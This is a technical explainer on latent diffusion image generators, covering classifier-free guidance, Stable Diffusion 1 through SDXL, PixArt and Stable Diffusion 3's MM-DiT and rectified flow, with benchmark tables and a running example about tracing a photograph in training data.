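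Text guidance requires a network that can also predict noise without a caption, so some captions are randomly replaced with empty ones during training. Ho and Salimans got about equally good results when they did this to 10% or 20% of captions, and worse results at 50%. Stable Diffusion 1 dropped 10% of captions, starting with version 1.3. When generating images, many programs let the user replace the empty prompt with a "negative prompt", which pushes the picture away from what it describes.

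The difference between the predictions made with and without the prompt indicates how to change the latent so that it fits the prompt better. Ho and Salimans derive this from Bayes' rule, by which a model that estimates how likely a picture is with and without a caption can, in principle, also estimate how well the caption fits the picture. Earlier systems, including Dhariwal and Nichol's, used a separately trained classifier to estimate this fit. Dropping some captions during training removes the need for a classifier, but generating an image with guidance then takes twice as many passes through the denoising network. Rombach and colleagues' ImageNet model slowed from 0.7 to 0.4 images per second with guidance on.

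Guidance can greatly improve the usual scores. On COCO captions, a guidance scale of 1.5 lowered the FID of Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model from 23.31 to 12.63. But more guidance isn't always better. The table shows Ho and Salimans's results for 128×128-pixel ImageNet pictures generated in 256 steps. The Inception score is higher when an image-recognition network can confidently assign each picture to a category and the batch covers many categories.

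| Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2.0 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5.0 | 21.53 | 421 |

As the guidance scale rises, the pictures keep getting easier to recognize, but FID gets worse again after 1.3 because the batch no longer has the variety of real photographs. Rombach and colleagues measured this loss of variety more directly with recall, the share of real images that have a generated image nearby in a space of numerical features. Recall fell from 0.62 without guidance to 0.55 at a scale of 1.25 and 0.48 at 1.5. Over the same range, precision, the share of generated images that are close to real ones, rose from 0.71 to 0.87.

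CompVis's example code for Stable Diffusion 1 uses a guidance scale of 7.5, far above the values that gave the best FID on ImageNet. People who type a prompt usually want one picture that matches it, and FID doesn't measure that. Raising the scale still reduces variety in this higher range. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), going from 3.5 to 7.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered recall and the Vendi score, which both measure diversity.

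Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, prove that increasing alignment with the prompt through guidance unavoidably moves the pictures away from what the model would produce for that prompt without guidance. They measure alignment by how strongly the model's own predictions associate a picture with the prompt. They measure departure by how far the guided pictures, as a group, differ from the unguided ones. Even with the best possible method, each further unit of alignment at guidance scale w adds w − 1 units of departure, which is 0.5 at a scale of 1.5 and 6.5 at a scale of 7.5. The proof assumes perfect noise predictions, which no trained network makes, but their measurements on several models fit the same pattern. Ordinary guidance was also less efficient than the theoretical best.

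How much guidance reduces variety depends on the prompt. Metzer and colleagues generated pictures of corgis in space with FLUX.2, a newer latent diffusion model from Black Forest Labs. Without guidance, the pictures varied widely in layout, light and pose. At a guidance scale of 6.25, a recommended setting for that model, every corgi had the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. Pictures of houses still varied in building and framing at scales up to 13.

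If someone generates four kiosks from four seeds and they look nearly identical, strong guidance alone may explain the similarity. Showing that the model copied a photograph requires comparing the outputs with that photograph. Ho and Salimans raised a different concern, that lost variety could do harm where the training data already underrepresents some groups or subjects.

### The experiments behind the latent design

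In 2021, Rombach and colleagues tested how much compression works best. They trained six diffusion models on 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet pictures, with downsampling factors from 1 to 32. The model with a factor of 1 worked directly on pixels, without an autoencoder. All six had between 391 and 396 million weights, and each trained for 2 million steps on one A100 GPU. The autoencoders were the codebook type, not the KL type that Stable Diffusion uses.

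| f | Grid | Images per step | Total images processed | FID of the autoencoder alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256×256 | 7 | 14 million | none used |
| 2 | 128×128 | 9 | 18 million | 0.16 |
| 4 | 64×64 | 40 | 80 million | 0.58 |
| 8 | 32×32 | 64 | 128 million | 1.14 |
| 16 | 16×16 | 112 | 224 million | 5.15 |
| 32 | 8×8 | 112 | 224 million | 31.83 |

After 2 million steps, the FID of the f = 8 model was 38 points better than that of the pixel model. The models at f = 1 and f = 2 improved slowly, which Rombach and colleagues attributed to the diffusion model having to do most of the perceptual compression itself. The f = 32 model improved quickly at first and then stalled because its autoencoder had discarded too much information. As the last column shows, real photographs had an FID of nearly 32 after being encoded and decoded by this autoencoder. Factors from 4 to 16 gave a good balance,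 and 4 and 8 did best when sampling speed was also considered.

Some of the gap of 38 arose because the f = 8 model trained on more images. It processed about nine times as many as the pixel model in the same number of steps, presumably because small latents leave room in memory for larger batches. Rombach and colleagues also compared the models after an equal 35 V100-days of computation and found a similar ordering. The experiment is good evidence that latents make better use of limited computation, but it doesn't show how well the pixel model would have done with much more training. Jiang and colleagues have since repeated the comparison at a far larger scale, and latent training was again faster.

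A second experiment, on inpainting (filling in masked parts of pictures), is fairer in this respect. Rombach and colleagues trained a pixel model and three versions of an f = 4 latent model, all with the same number of weights, for six passes over the same photographs. Two of the versions differed in how they regularized the autoencoder, and the third used an autoencoder without attention layers.

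| Model | Hours per pass | Images generated per second at 512×512 | FID after six passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 20.7 | 0.07 | 24.7 |
| Latent, KL | 7.7 | 0.34 | 15.2 |
| Latent, codebook | 7.0 | 0.34 | 15.0 |
| Latent, codebook, no attention | 6.7 | 0.36 | 16.0 |

Rombach and colleagues summarize this as a speed-up of at least 2.7 times and an FID at least 1.6 times better, though the version without attention falls just short of the second figure, at 1.55. All the models were trained on the same photographs for the same number of passes, so the number of images can't explain this difference in quality.

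Rombach and colleagues also trained a larger f = 4 model on ImageNet to compete with the best pixel-space models. With a guidance scale of 1.5, it reached an FID of 3.60 after 271 V100-days of training, plus 29 for the autoencoder. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model took 962 V100-days to train and reached an FID of 4.59. The latent model also generated images almost six times as fast.

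Rombach and colleagues named two technical limits of their design. A latent diffusion model is slower than a GAN because it takes its denoising steps one after another, while a GAN produces a picture in a single pass. The autoencoder also loses some detail, even at f = 4, which can limit results in tasks that need pixel-level precision. They suspected that this already held back their super-resolution models, which turn small pictures into large, sharp ones. Even so, when people compared enlargements from a latent model and a comparable pixel model side by side, they preferred the latent model's version 71% of the time.

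## From Stable Diffusion 1 to SDXL

Stable Diffusion grew out of Rombach and colleagues' latent diffusion paper. Two of the paper's authors, Robin Rombach of the CompVis group at LMU Munich and Patrick Esser of the video-editing company Runway, led the work. Stability AI, a London startup, donated computing time, and LAION, a German nonprofit, supplied the captioned images. CompVis lists 150,000 hours of A100 time for version 1, or about 24 days on the 256 chips it used.

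Researchers could apply for the weights before the public release of version 1.4 on August 22, 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* states that the license, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allows commercial use, but anyone who distributes the model or offers a service based on it has to pass on the license. The license also restricts uses such as breaking the law, generating false information and discriminating against people (Willison, 2022). Willison writes that the crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing".

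The model needed 6.9 GB of graphics memory, so many home computers could run it. Because the weights are open, outsiders can also learn more about the training images by computing the loss on a particular picture or turning off the output filter.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 both continue from version 1.2, although their numbers suggest that 1.5 continues from 1.4. Version 1.2 had already trained for 946,000 steps. Version 1.4 added 225,000 steps and, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, version 1.5 added 595,000 on the same selection of images. The two models therefore share most of their training.

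### Inside the U-Net

The denoising network in all versions up to SDXL is a U-Net, named after the shape of its diagram. It shrinks the noisy latent in stages and then enlarges it. For a 512×512 picture, Stable Diffusion 1 starts with a 64×64 grid and shrinks it to 8×8, while the number of channels grows from 320 to 1,280. The network then enlarges the grid to 64×64, and a last convolution outputs four channels of predicted noise.

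Each stage contains residual blocks, which apply 3-by-3 convolutions and add the result to their input. They also receive the noise level. In most stages, a transformer block follows each residual block. It has a self-attention layer, in which positions in the grid exchange information; a cross-attention layer, in which they receive information from the prompt; and a small feed-forward network.

Shrinking the grid lets each convolution cover more of the picture. On the 64×64 grid, a 3-by-3 filter spans about 24 pixels of the final picture, enough for a tile on Ines's kiosk. On the 8×8 grid, the same filter size spans 192 pixels and can relate the roof to the quay. But the noise differs at every position, so the network also needs information from the fine grid to predict it. Skip connections provide this information by attaching the output of each stage on the way down to the input of the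 matching stage on the way up, as extra channels (*SD-Acc*, 2025).

Stable Diffusion's U-Net seems to depend little on its middle block. Kim, Song and colleagues (2023), in *BK-SDM*, removed this block, which holds about 11% of the U-Net's weights, and the images hardly got worse even without retraining. They concluded that the outer stages, which have larger grids and skip connections, play a crucial role.

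A fine-tuning experiment also suggests that the outer stages matter, at least for texture. In *Quantitative Comparison of Fine-Tuning Techniques for Pretrained Latent Diffusion Models*, Debuysère, Trouvé and colleagues (2025) trained SDXL further on 100,000 radar images, which have a grain unlike that of photographs. The weights changed most in the first residual blocks of the U-Net's downsampling path and the last layers of its upsampling path.

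### Three generations compared

| | Stable Diffusion 1.4/1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.0/2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net weights | 860 million | 865 million | 2.6 billion |
| Text encoder | CLIP ViT-L | OpenCLIP ViT-H | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG |
| Context dimension | 768 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Native resolution | 512×512 | 512×512 or 768×768 | about 1024×1024, in many shapes |
| Autoencoder | original | same encoder, fine-tuned decoder | same design, trained from scratch |

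The context dimension is the length of the vector that the text encoder outputs for each token. A longer vector can carry more information about a word and its surroundings.

Stability AI released version 2.0 in November 2022. The U-Net has the same arrangement of blocks as in version 1, but the company trained it from scratch. The main change was the text encoder, OpenCLIP, which LAION developed as an open counterpart to OpenAI's CLIP. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* credits OpenCLIP with greatly improving the pictures.

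Users had often added the name of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski to prompts to get polished pictures. Willison reported that this no longer worked after the change, and he attributed the failure to the new text encoder. That is plausible, because the U-Net receives a name only as the encoder's vectors. But Stability AI had also retrained the U-Net on a different selection of images, so the failure alone doesn't show which component had lost the link between the name and the style.

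The larger native resolution came from a version trained for 768-by-768 pictures. Its U-Net predicts a mixture of noise and clean latent, known as v:

v = √aₜ · ε − √(1 − aₜ) · z

At the highest noise levels, the input is almost all noise, so a network that predicts ε can do well by nearly copying its input. A network that predicts v has to estimate the picture, because v is close to −z at those levels.

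Version 2.0 also used a strict filter against adult images. Two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1, which it had fine-tuned from 2.0 with a looser filter and the same architecture.

### A larger U-Net and two text encoders

SDXL followed in July 2023, and researchers still build on it. *Teacher-Feature Drifting* (2026), for example, describes how to turn it into a one-step generator. Most of SDXL's additional weights are in transformer blocks. The table compares the stages of the two U-Nets at their usual image sizes, 512×512 for versions 1 and 2 and 1024×1024 for SDXL.

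| Channels | Grid in versions 1 and 2 | Transformer blocks after each residual block | Grid in SDXL | Transformer blocks after each residual block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 64×64 | 1 | 128×128 | 0 |
| 640 | 32×32 | 1 | 64×64 | 2 |
| 1,280 | 16×16 | 1 | 32×32 | 10 |
| 1,280 | 8×8 | 0 | no such stage | – |

Each stage has two residual blocks on the way down and three on the way up. Not counting the middle block, the older U-Net has 15 transformer blocks and SDXL has 60. Podell and colleagues left transformer blocks out of SDXL's largest grid for efficiency. Self-attention compares every position with every other, so a 128×128 grid requires about 268 million comparisons and a 32×32 grid about 1 million.

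SDXL may have more transformer blocks than it needs. In *Progressive Knowledge Distillation Of Stable Diffusion XL Using Layer Level Loss*, Gupta, Jaddipal and colleagues (2024) cut the U-Net to 1.3 billion weights, mostly by removing these blocks, and retrained it to imitate the original. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of pictures, people preferred the smaller model's picture 52.8% of the time. The smaller model also learned from fine-tuned versions of SDXL and from pictures made by the commercial generator Midjourney, and this extra training may have made up for some of the lost capacity.

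SDXL runs each prompt through two text encoders. For each token, CLIP ViT-L returns 768 numbers and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG returns 1,280, which SDXL joins into one vector of 2,048. The U-Net receives these vectors through cross-attention, as in earlier versions. OpenCLIP also produces a single vector that summarizes the whole prompt, which SDXL adds to the U-Net's noise-level signal.

The larger encoders didn't solve every problem with prompts. Podell and colleagues show a penguin generated with a red hat and blue gloves, although the prompt specified a blue hat and red gloves. They suspect the text encoders cause such errors, because they were originally trained to compress each caption into a single vector, which may not preserve which color belongs to which object.

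### Conditioning on the original size

A latent diffusion model trains on images of a fixed minimum size, and many images on the web are smaller. Developers could either discard the small images, or enlarge them and risk teaching the model to produce blurry results. Discarding every image with a side shorter than 256 pixels, the size at which SDXL's training began, would have removed 39% of its pre-training data.

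Podell and colleagues enlarged the small pictures and gave the U-Net each one's original size. Suppose Ines's blog shows her kiosk photograph at only 240 by 180 pixels. A company with a 256-pixel minimum would never train on that file. SDXL's method enlarges the photograph and gives the network its original height and width, 180 and 240, along with the caption. The network can then learn to associate small original sizes with blur. With the same prompt and seed, a user who asks for an original size of 1024 by 1024 gets a sharper picture than one who asks for 256 by 256.

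A picture's low resolution is therefore no reason to assume that SDXL's developers left it out, and it isn't safe to assume this for the older models either. CompVis lists no minimum image size for the first 237,000 training steps, although Podell and colleagues write that training for versions 1.4 and 1.5 excluded every image with a side below 512 pixels. Those first steps ran at 256 by 256 pixels and processed about 485 million images, counting repeats.

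To test size conditioning, Podell and colleagues trained three models on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels and generated 5,000 pictures with each.

| Training images | Size conditioning | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those at least 512 pixels on each side | no | 43.84 | 110.64 |
| All | no | 39.76 | 211.50 |
| All | yes | 36.53 | 215.34 |

Using all the images nearly doubled the Inception score. Size conditioning improved FID by another 3.2 points but barely changed the Inception score. SDXL would probably have lost less by discarding small images than this test suggests. Only 70,000 ImageNet pictures, about 5% of the collection, met the 512-pixel minimum, and Podell and colleagues attribute the poor result of training on them alone to overfitting. SDXL would still have had 61% of a much larger set.

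### Crops and picture shapes

Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion often cut off heads and other parts of objects. Podell and colleagues trace this to how training images were prepared. All images in a batch must have the same dimensions, so a typical program shrinks each one until its shorter side fits, then cuts a square from a random place along the longer side. The square may leave out a cat's head, for example, and a model trained on many such squares learns to generate images that are cropped in the same way.

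SDXL's training still crops pictures at random, but the network now receives the position of each crop. If Ines's original file measures 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, the computer shrinks it to 768 by 512 and picks a left edge between 0 and 256. With a left edge of 200, the crop might lose half the kiosk, and the network receives the coordinates (0, 200), which mean that nothing was cut from the top and 200 pixels were cut from the left. At generation time, the usual setting is (0, 0). Square training pictures always have these coordinates because they need no cropping. Since objects in large datasets tend to be near the center of the picture, this setting favors complete, centered objects.

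In the last stage of training, SDXL also learned to make non-square images. Podell and colleagues sorted the training images into 40 shapes, from 512×2048 to 2048×512, all with roughly the same number of pixels. Each batch contained images of one shape, and the network received that shape's height and width as two additional inputs.

That makes six numbers, two each for original size, crop position and target shape. Podell and colleagues' example code uses sine and cosine functions to expand each number into 256 values, then combines the results with the prompt's summary vector. These inputs complicate a loss-based membership test. Ines would have to supply a size and a crop position along with her photograph. The right size depends on which copy the company collected, since a travel site might have reposted the photograph at half the width.

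This last training stage also used offset noise, which shifts all the noise in a channel up or down by a small random amount. The offset partly addresses the brightness problem that Lin and colleagues found, because the average of a noisy channel is then a less reliable guide to the average of the clean one. In Debuysère and colleagues' experiments with radar images, training without the offset produced grayer pictures with less contrast.

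### The optional refiner

SDXL's pictures sometimes had poor local detail, especially in faces and busy backgrounds. Podell and colleagues therefore trained another latent diffusion model, the refiner, on high-quality, high-resolution images. It uses the same autoencoder and specializes in the 200 lowest of the 1,000 noise levels, where the layout is already settled and mostly detail remains to be filled in.

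Stability AI's *SD-XL 1.0-base Model Card* describes two ways to use the base model with a refiner. The base model can stop early and pass a still-noisy latent to the refiner. In the example code, the base model does the first 32 of 40 steps and the refiner does the last 8. Alternatively, the base model finishes its latent, and the refiner adds some noise and then removes it, which takes slightly longer. Either way, the computer has to load two large models, and two networks with different training shape the picture. If a detail in the picture matches a photograph, it could come from the refiner's training images rather than the base model's.

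### User preferences and FID

Podell and colleagues asked people to choose their favorite among pictures from four models.

| Model | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| SDXL with refiner | 48.44% |
| SDXL base model | 36.93% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.91% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6.71% |

Together, the two SDXL options received 85% of the choices. Adding the refiner made a much smaller difference than moving from the earlier models to SDXL. Version 2.1 did slightly worse than the older version 1.5. In a separate study of how well pictures followed their prompts, people preferred a pre-release version of SDXL to Midjourney 5.1 in 54.9% of 17,153 comparisons.

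FID ranked the models differently, with SDXL the worst of the three generations on 10,000 captions from COCO. SDXL also improved only slightly on an automatic measure of how well pictures match their captions. Podell and colleagues cite earlier work in which FID on COCO tended to get worse as pictures became more attractive. One likely reason is that COCO consists of everyday photographs, and polished, carefully lit pictures resemble them less. Podell and colleagues still consider FID reasonable for their ImageNet test, because the image-recognition network used to compute it was trained on ImageNet.

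SDXL's developers also briefly tried replacing the U-Net with denoising networks based mainly on transformers. They saw no immediate benefit but expected that careful tuning would eventually make much larger networks of this kind practical.

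## PixArt and Stable Diffusion 3

By the time SDXL came out, a transformer-based denoising network had already done well on ImageNet. Peebles and Xie (2023), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, kept Stable Diffusion's autoencoder but replaced its U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They called this a diffusion transformer, or DiT. PixArt and Stable Diffusion 3 both build on it.

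### A latent as a sequence of patches

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, called tokens. To turn a latent into a sequence, a DiT cuts it into square patches. If the latent has I positions along each side and each patch has p, the number of tokens is

T = (I / p)²

A 1024×1024 picture has a 128×128 latent at a downsampling factor of 8. Splitting the latent into 2×2 patches gives (128 / 2)² = 4,096 tokens, each covering 16×16 pixels. In a four-channel latent, each patch holds 16 numbers, which a learned matrix turns into a longer vector (1,152 numbers in the largest DiT).

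Attention by itself ignores a token's position, so the network adds sine and cosine values to each token that encode its patch's row and column. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, 28 in the largest DiT. Each block has a self-attention layer and a feed-forward network, like the transformer blocks in a U-Net but without cross-attention. A last layer turns each token into a 2×2 patch of predicted noise, and the network puts the patches back in their places in the grid.

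The grid stays the same size throughout, unlike in a U-Net, and a patch on the kiosk's roof can exchange information with one on the quay from the first block onward. This requires about 16.8 million comparisons between patches in every attention layer.

Peebles and Xie trained 12 models, combining four network sizes with patches of 8×8, 4×4 and 2×2. Bigger networks and smaller patches both improved FID. The amount of computation in one pass mattered more than the number of weights. Their smallest network with 2×2 patches did about as well as the next size up with 4×4 patches, which needs a similar amount of computation. Extra sampling steps couldn't make up for a smaller network. The second-largest model had an FID of 25.9 with 1,000 steps, while the largest reached 23.7 with 128 steps and a fifth of the computation.

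After longer training, the largest DiT reached an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 3.60 for Rombach and colleagues' best model at the same guidance scale. Its recall was also higher, at 0.57 compared with 0.48, so the better FID didn't come from reduced variety. The two models used different autoencoders and different amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the U-Net with a transformer, but it does show that a latent diffusion model can work well without a U-Net.

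The DiT also takes the noise level and the ImageNet category as inputs. Each block first brings the numbers in a token to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies them by scales and adds shifts that a small network computes from the noise level and category. Further scales, which start at zero, control how much each layer changes the token, so an untrained block passes its input through unchanged. This method, adaLN-Zero, gave a better FID than cross-attention and took less computation.

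But every patch gets the same scales and shifts. That suits a category label, which describes the whole picture, but it works less well for text such as "blue kiosk, snow", where the words describe different parts of the picture.

### PixArt-α

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *PIXART-α*, adapted the DiT to full captions. The project came from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and universities in Dalian and Hong Kong, not from CompVis or Stability AI. PixArt-α uses the frozen four-channel autoencoder from the first generation of Stable Diffusion, but its denoising network has a different design and separately trained weights. Ines therefore can't infer whether PixArt-α trained on a photograph from its presence in Stable Diffusion's training set.

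PixArt-α also uses a different text encoder, Flan-T5-XXL, a version of Google's T5 language model that was trained on text alone rather than on matching captions with pictures. The encoder has 4.3 billion weights, about seven times as many as the denoising network. It accepts 120 tokens instead of the usual 77 because much of the training set had long, detailed captions written by a vision-language model.

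The caption's vectors enter through a cross-attention layer in each block, between the self-attention layer and the feed-forward network. Chen and colleagues set the output of this layer to zero at the start of training, which let them load the weights of a DiT that already generated ImageNet pictures without disturbing what it had learned.

They also found a way to make the network smaller. In the original DiT, each block has its own layer for computing six sets of scales and shifts from the noise level and category. With 1,152 numbers per set, this layer needs about 8 million weights, or 223 million across 28 blocks, which is 27% of the network. PixArt-α computes the six sets once, from the noise level alone, and each block adds a learned correction:

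S⁽ⁱ⁾ = S + E⁽ⁱ⁾

S holds the six shared sets, and E⁽ⁱ⁾ is the correction for block i, which has only 6,912 weights. The change reduced the network from 833 million to 611 million weights and training memory from 29 to 23 GB. FID got slightly worse, though Chen and colleagues judged the pictures equally good.

Training went in stages, from cheap, small pictures to expensive, large ones.

| Training material | Picture size | Steps | V100-days |
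|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 256×256 | 300,000 | 88 |
| Pictures with detailed captions | 256×256 | 150,000 | 672 |
| Attractive pictures | 256×256 | 90,000 | 416 |
| Attractive pictures | 512×512 | 100,000 | 320 |
| Attractive pictures | 1024×1024 | 16,000 | 160 |

Only a tenth of the computation went into full-size pictures. Starting with ImageNet seems to have helped, because a version that didn't still produced distorted objects, even with 200,000 extra steps to compensate.

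Chen and colleagues assume that an A100 is 2.2 times as fast as a V100, which makes the total of 1,656 V100-days equal to 753 A100-days. That is 12% of the 6,250 A100-days they give for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which matches CompVis's figure of 150,000 hours. They estimate the cost at $28,400, compared with $320,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. An earlier version of the *PixArt-α* paper gives slightly lower figures of 675 A100-days and $26,000. Neither total includes writing the captions, which took about a day on 64 V100s and would add 4%, or training T5 and the autoencoder, which the team obtained already trained.

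Chen and colleagues also stress that PixArt-α trained on only 25 million images, compared with 2 billion for Stable Diffusion 1.5. These figures count distinct images, regardless of how often the network processed each one. The batch sizes and step counts imply that the network processed each of the 10 million images in the detailed-caption stage about 170 times. A smaller training set is less likely to include Ines's photograph, but if it does, the network gets many more chances to learn it.

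Fifty people ranked pictures for 300 prompts, and PixArt-α did better than SDXL, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2 on both quality and fit with the prompt. Automatic tests give conflicting results on fit with the prompt. On T2I-CompBench, which uses prompts with several objects and attributes, PixArt-α scored 0.67 for giving objects the right colors and SDXL scored 0.59. On GenEval, a similar benchmark, Esser and colleagues list PixArt-α at 0.07 for assigning colors to two objects and SDXL at 0.23. The evidence that PixArt-α was cheap to train is stronger than the evidence that it follows prompts better than SDXL.

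### PixArt-Σ

In *PixArt-Σ* (March 2024), Chen, Ge and colleagues, largely the same team as before, described a successor to PixArt-α that can generate pictures at 4K resolution. They started with PixArt-α's weights from the 256-pixel stage and fine-tuned them on 33 million larger pictures, with captions of up to 300 tokens. Training the 1024-pixel version took 9% of the GPU time that PixArt-α had needed. The images used to train those earlier weights therefore also shaped PixArt-Σ, even where they are missing from its own dataset.

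PixArt-Σ also replaced PixArt-α's autoencoder with SDXL's. The two autoencoders produce incompatible latents, yet the denoising network adapted within about 2,000 steps, which suggests that much of what it had learned about pictures wasn't tied to one latent space. A shared autoencoder is therefore poor evidence of a shared history, because PixArt-Σ uses SDXL's autoencoder but its denoising network descends from PixArt-α.

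Attention takes much more computation on large pictures. A 4K picture (3840 by 2160 pixels) has 32,400 patches, about eight times as many as a 1024-by-1024 picture, and needs about 63 times as many comparisons. PixArt-Σ can merge the keys and values of each 2×2 group of patches into one key and one value, while every patch keeps its own query, so each query is compared with a quarter as many keys. Chen and colleagues did this only in the later blocks, where it harmed FID least. This cut the time to generate a 4K picture from 91 to 60 seconds.

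The name PixArt can also refer to the design alone. For example, *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes training a PixArt network on small synthetic pictures. A result about "a PixArt model" may therefore not be about the weights that the Huawei-led team trained.

### Joint attention in Stable Diffusion 3

For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues at Stability AI also moved to a transformer, but changed how it processes the text. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that in cross-attention, information flows only from the text to the picture. The vector for "blue" stays the same from the first layer to the last, regardless of the picture. Stable Diffusion 3's network, the multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), updates the text vectors along with the picture.

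Three frozen text encoders process each prompt: the two CLIP models from SDXL and the T5-XXL encoder, which has 4.7 billion weights. The CLIP models together produce 77 vectors of 2,048 numbers, which the program pads with zeros to 4,096, and T5 produces another 77 vectors of 4,096. The program joins the two sets end to end into a sequence of 154 tokens. The CLIP models also produce a summary vector of the whole prompt, which the program uses with the noise level to set the scales and shifts.

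Each block then works as follows:

1. One set of weights computes queries, keys and values for the text tokens, and a separate set does so for the picture's patches.
2. The block joins the two sequences. For a 1024-by-1024 picture, this gives 154 + 4,096 = 4,250 tokens.
3. Every token attends to every other, with the same attention formula as before. A patch on the kiosk's wall can draw on "blue", and "blue" can draw on the wall.
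4. The sequences separate again, and each goes through its own feed-forward network.

Esser and colleagues gave text and patches separate weights because the two represent very different things. In their comparison on a set of 12 million captioned images, MM-DiT clearly did better than both a network with PixArt's cross-attention and one that used the same weights for text and patches. Using a third set of weights to treat CLIP and T5 tokens separately improved results only slightly.

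Separate weights roughly double the size of the network at a given depth, and later work casts doubt on whether the increase is worthwhile. *DiT-Air* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that a standard DiT applied to the joined sequence performs about as well as PixArt-style and MM-DiT designs and makes better use of its weights. MM-DiT also processes text and patches together, so the two studies disagree mainly about separate weights, not joint attention.

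The large T5 encoder is partly optional. Training replaced each encoder's output with zeros 46.4% of the time, independently of the others, so all three were missing in about 10% of cases (0.464³). Those cases provide the prompt-free predictions that guidance needs, and the random removal also trained the network to work with any subset of the encoders. In side-by-side comparisons with pictures made using T5, pictures made without it won 50% of the time on visual appeal and 46% on following the prompt, but only 38% on lettering. T5 takes about 19 GB of memory, which users who don't need written words in their pictures can save by leaving it out. *E-MMDiT* (2025) describes a more recent trend of replacing T5 with a lighter language model.

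### Rectified flow

Stable Diffusion 3 also mixes pictures with noise in a different way. Earlier versions multiplied the latent by √aₜ and the noise by √(1 − aₜ). Rectified flow uses a straight line between the two:

zₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

Here x₀ is the clean latent, and t runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a latent has only two numbers, 2.0 and −1.0, and the noise is −0.4 and 0.6.

| t | First number | Second number |
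|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean latent) | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 (pure noise) | −0.4 | 0.6 |

Each quarter of the way changes the numbers by the same amount, −0.6 and 0.4. The direction from latent to noise, ε − x₀, is (−2.4, 1.6) at every point on the line. The network learns to predict this direction, called the velocity, from the noisy latent, t and the prompt y:

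L = average of ‖(ε − x₀) − v̂(zₜ, t, y)‖²

To generate a picture, the computer starts at t = 1 and moves against the predicted velocity:

zₛ = zₜ − (t − s) · v̂

With a perfect prediction, one step from t = 1 to s = 0 would recover the latent: (−0.4, 0.6) − (−2.4, 1.6) = (2.0, −1.0). In practice, the network can still only predict an average, so the sampler needs several steps. It can take fewer steps on a nearly straight path than on a more curved one because errors build up more slowly.

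The line also ends in pure noise, which avoids the brightness problem that Lin and colleagues found in earlier versions.

Esser and colleagues argue that the velocity is easier to predict near the ends of the line than in the middle. Near t = 0, the input is almost the clean latent and holds hardly any information about the noise. The best prediction for the noise is therefore its mean, zero, and the network gets the rest of the velocity by reversing the sign of its input. Near t = 1, the input is almost all noise, and the best prediction for the latent is the average of the latents that fit the prompt. In the middle, the network has to separate picture from noise in each number.

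They therefore trained more often on middle values of t. The program draws a number u from a standard bell curve and sets t = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). About 73% of the resulting values fall between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 50% if all values were equally likely, and fewer than 3% fall below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Larger pictures also need higher noise levels. A uniformly gray wall, for example, covers more latent positions in a larger picture, so averaging over them reveals its color through more noise. For 1024 by 1024 pixels, Esser and colleagues shifted the noise levels upward, so that t = 0.5 became 0.75.

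### Comparing 61 formulations

"Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis" tests whether rectified flow is better by training the same network with 61 combinations of noise schedule, prediction target and distribution of t, each on two datasets. It ranks the combinations by FID and by how well the pictures match their captions, then averages the ranks across 24 settings that vary the dataset, the sampler and whether the weights are averaged over recent training steps. A lower average rank is better.

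| Formulation | All settings | 5 sampling steps | 50 sampling steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified flow, mostly middle values of t | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Noise prediction, earlier Stable Diffusion schedule | 2.88 | 4.25 | 2.75 |
| Rectified flow, all values of t equally likely | 5.67 | 6.50 | 5.75 |
| v-prediction, earlier Stable Diffusion schedule | 6.83 | 5.75 | 7.75 |

Plain rectified flow ranked below the method that Stable Diffusion 1 used. It ranked higher only when training drew the timestep t from a different distribution, and its advantage was largest when sampling took few steps.

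Ranks also make the gap look larger than it was. With 25 steps on the captioned web images, the winner had an FID of 89.9 and the older method 90.3. (These scores aren't comparable with other FID scores, because Esser and colleagues computed them with a different image-recognition network.) Esser and colleagues also tried 30 versions of the winning family's bell curve and only one of the older method, which gave the winning family more chances to rank first. The experiment is a good reason to prefer the new formulation for fast sampling, but the choice of formulation probably explains little of the difference between SDXL's pictures and Stable Diffusion 3's.

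### Scaling to 8 billion weights

The number of blocks, d, sets the size of an MM-DiT. Each token has 64 × d numbers, and each attention layer runs d times in parallel with different weights. The largest model has 38 blocks, 2,432 numbers per token and about 8 billion weights.

Esser and colleagues trained models of several sizes for 500,000 steps on 256-by-256-pixel images, in batches of 4,096. They tracked the validation loss, which is the average prediction error on a separate set of images from COCO. The loss fell smoothly as model size and training time increased, and it showed no sign of leveling off. Lower loss also correlated with better scores on automatic benchmarks and with human preferences, so developers can use it to predict whether more training is likely to improve a model.

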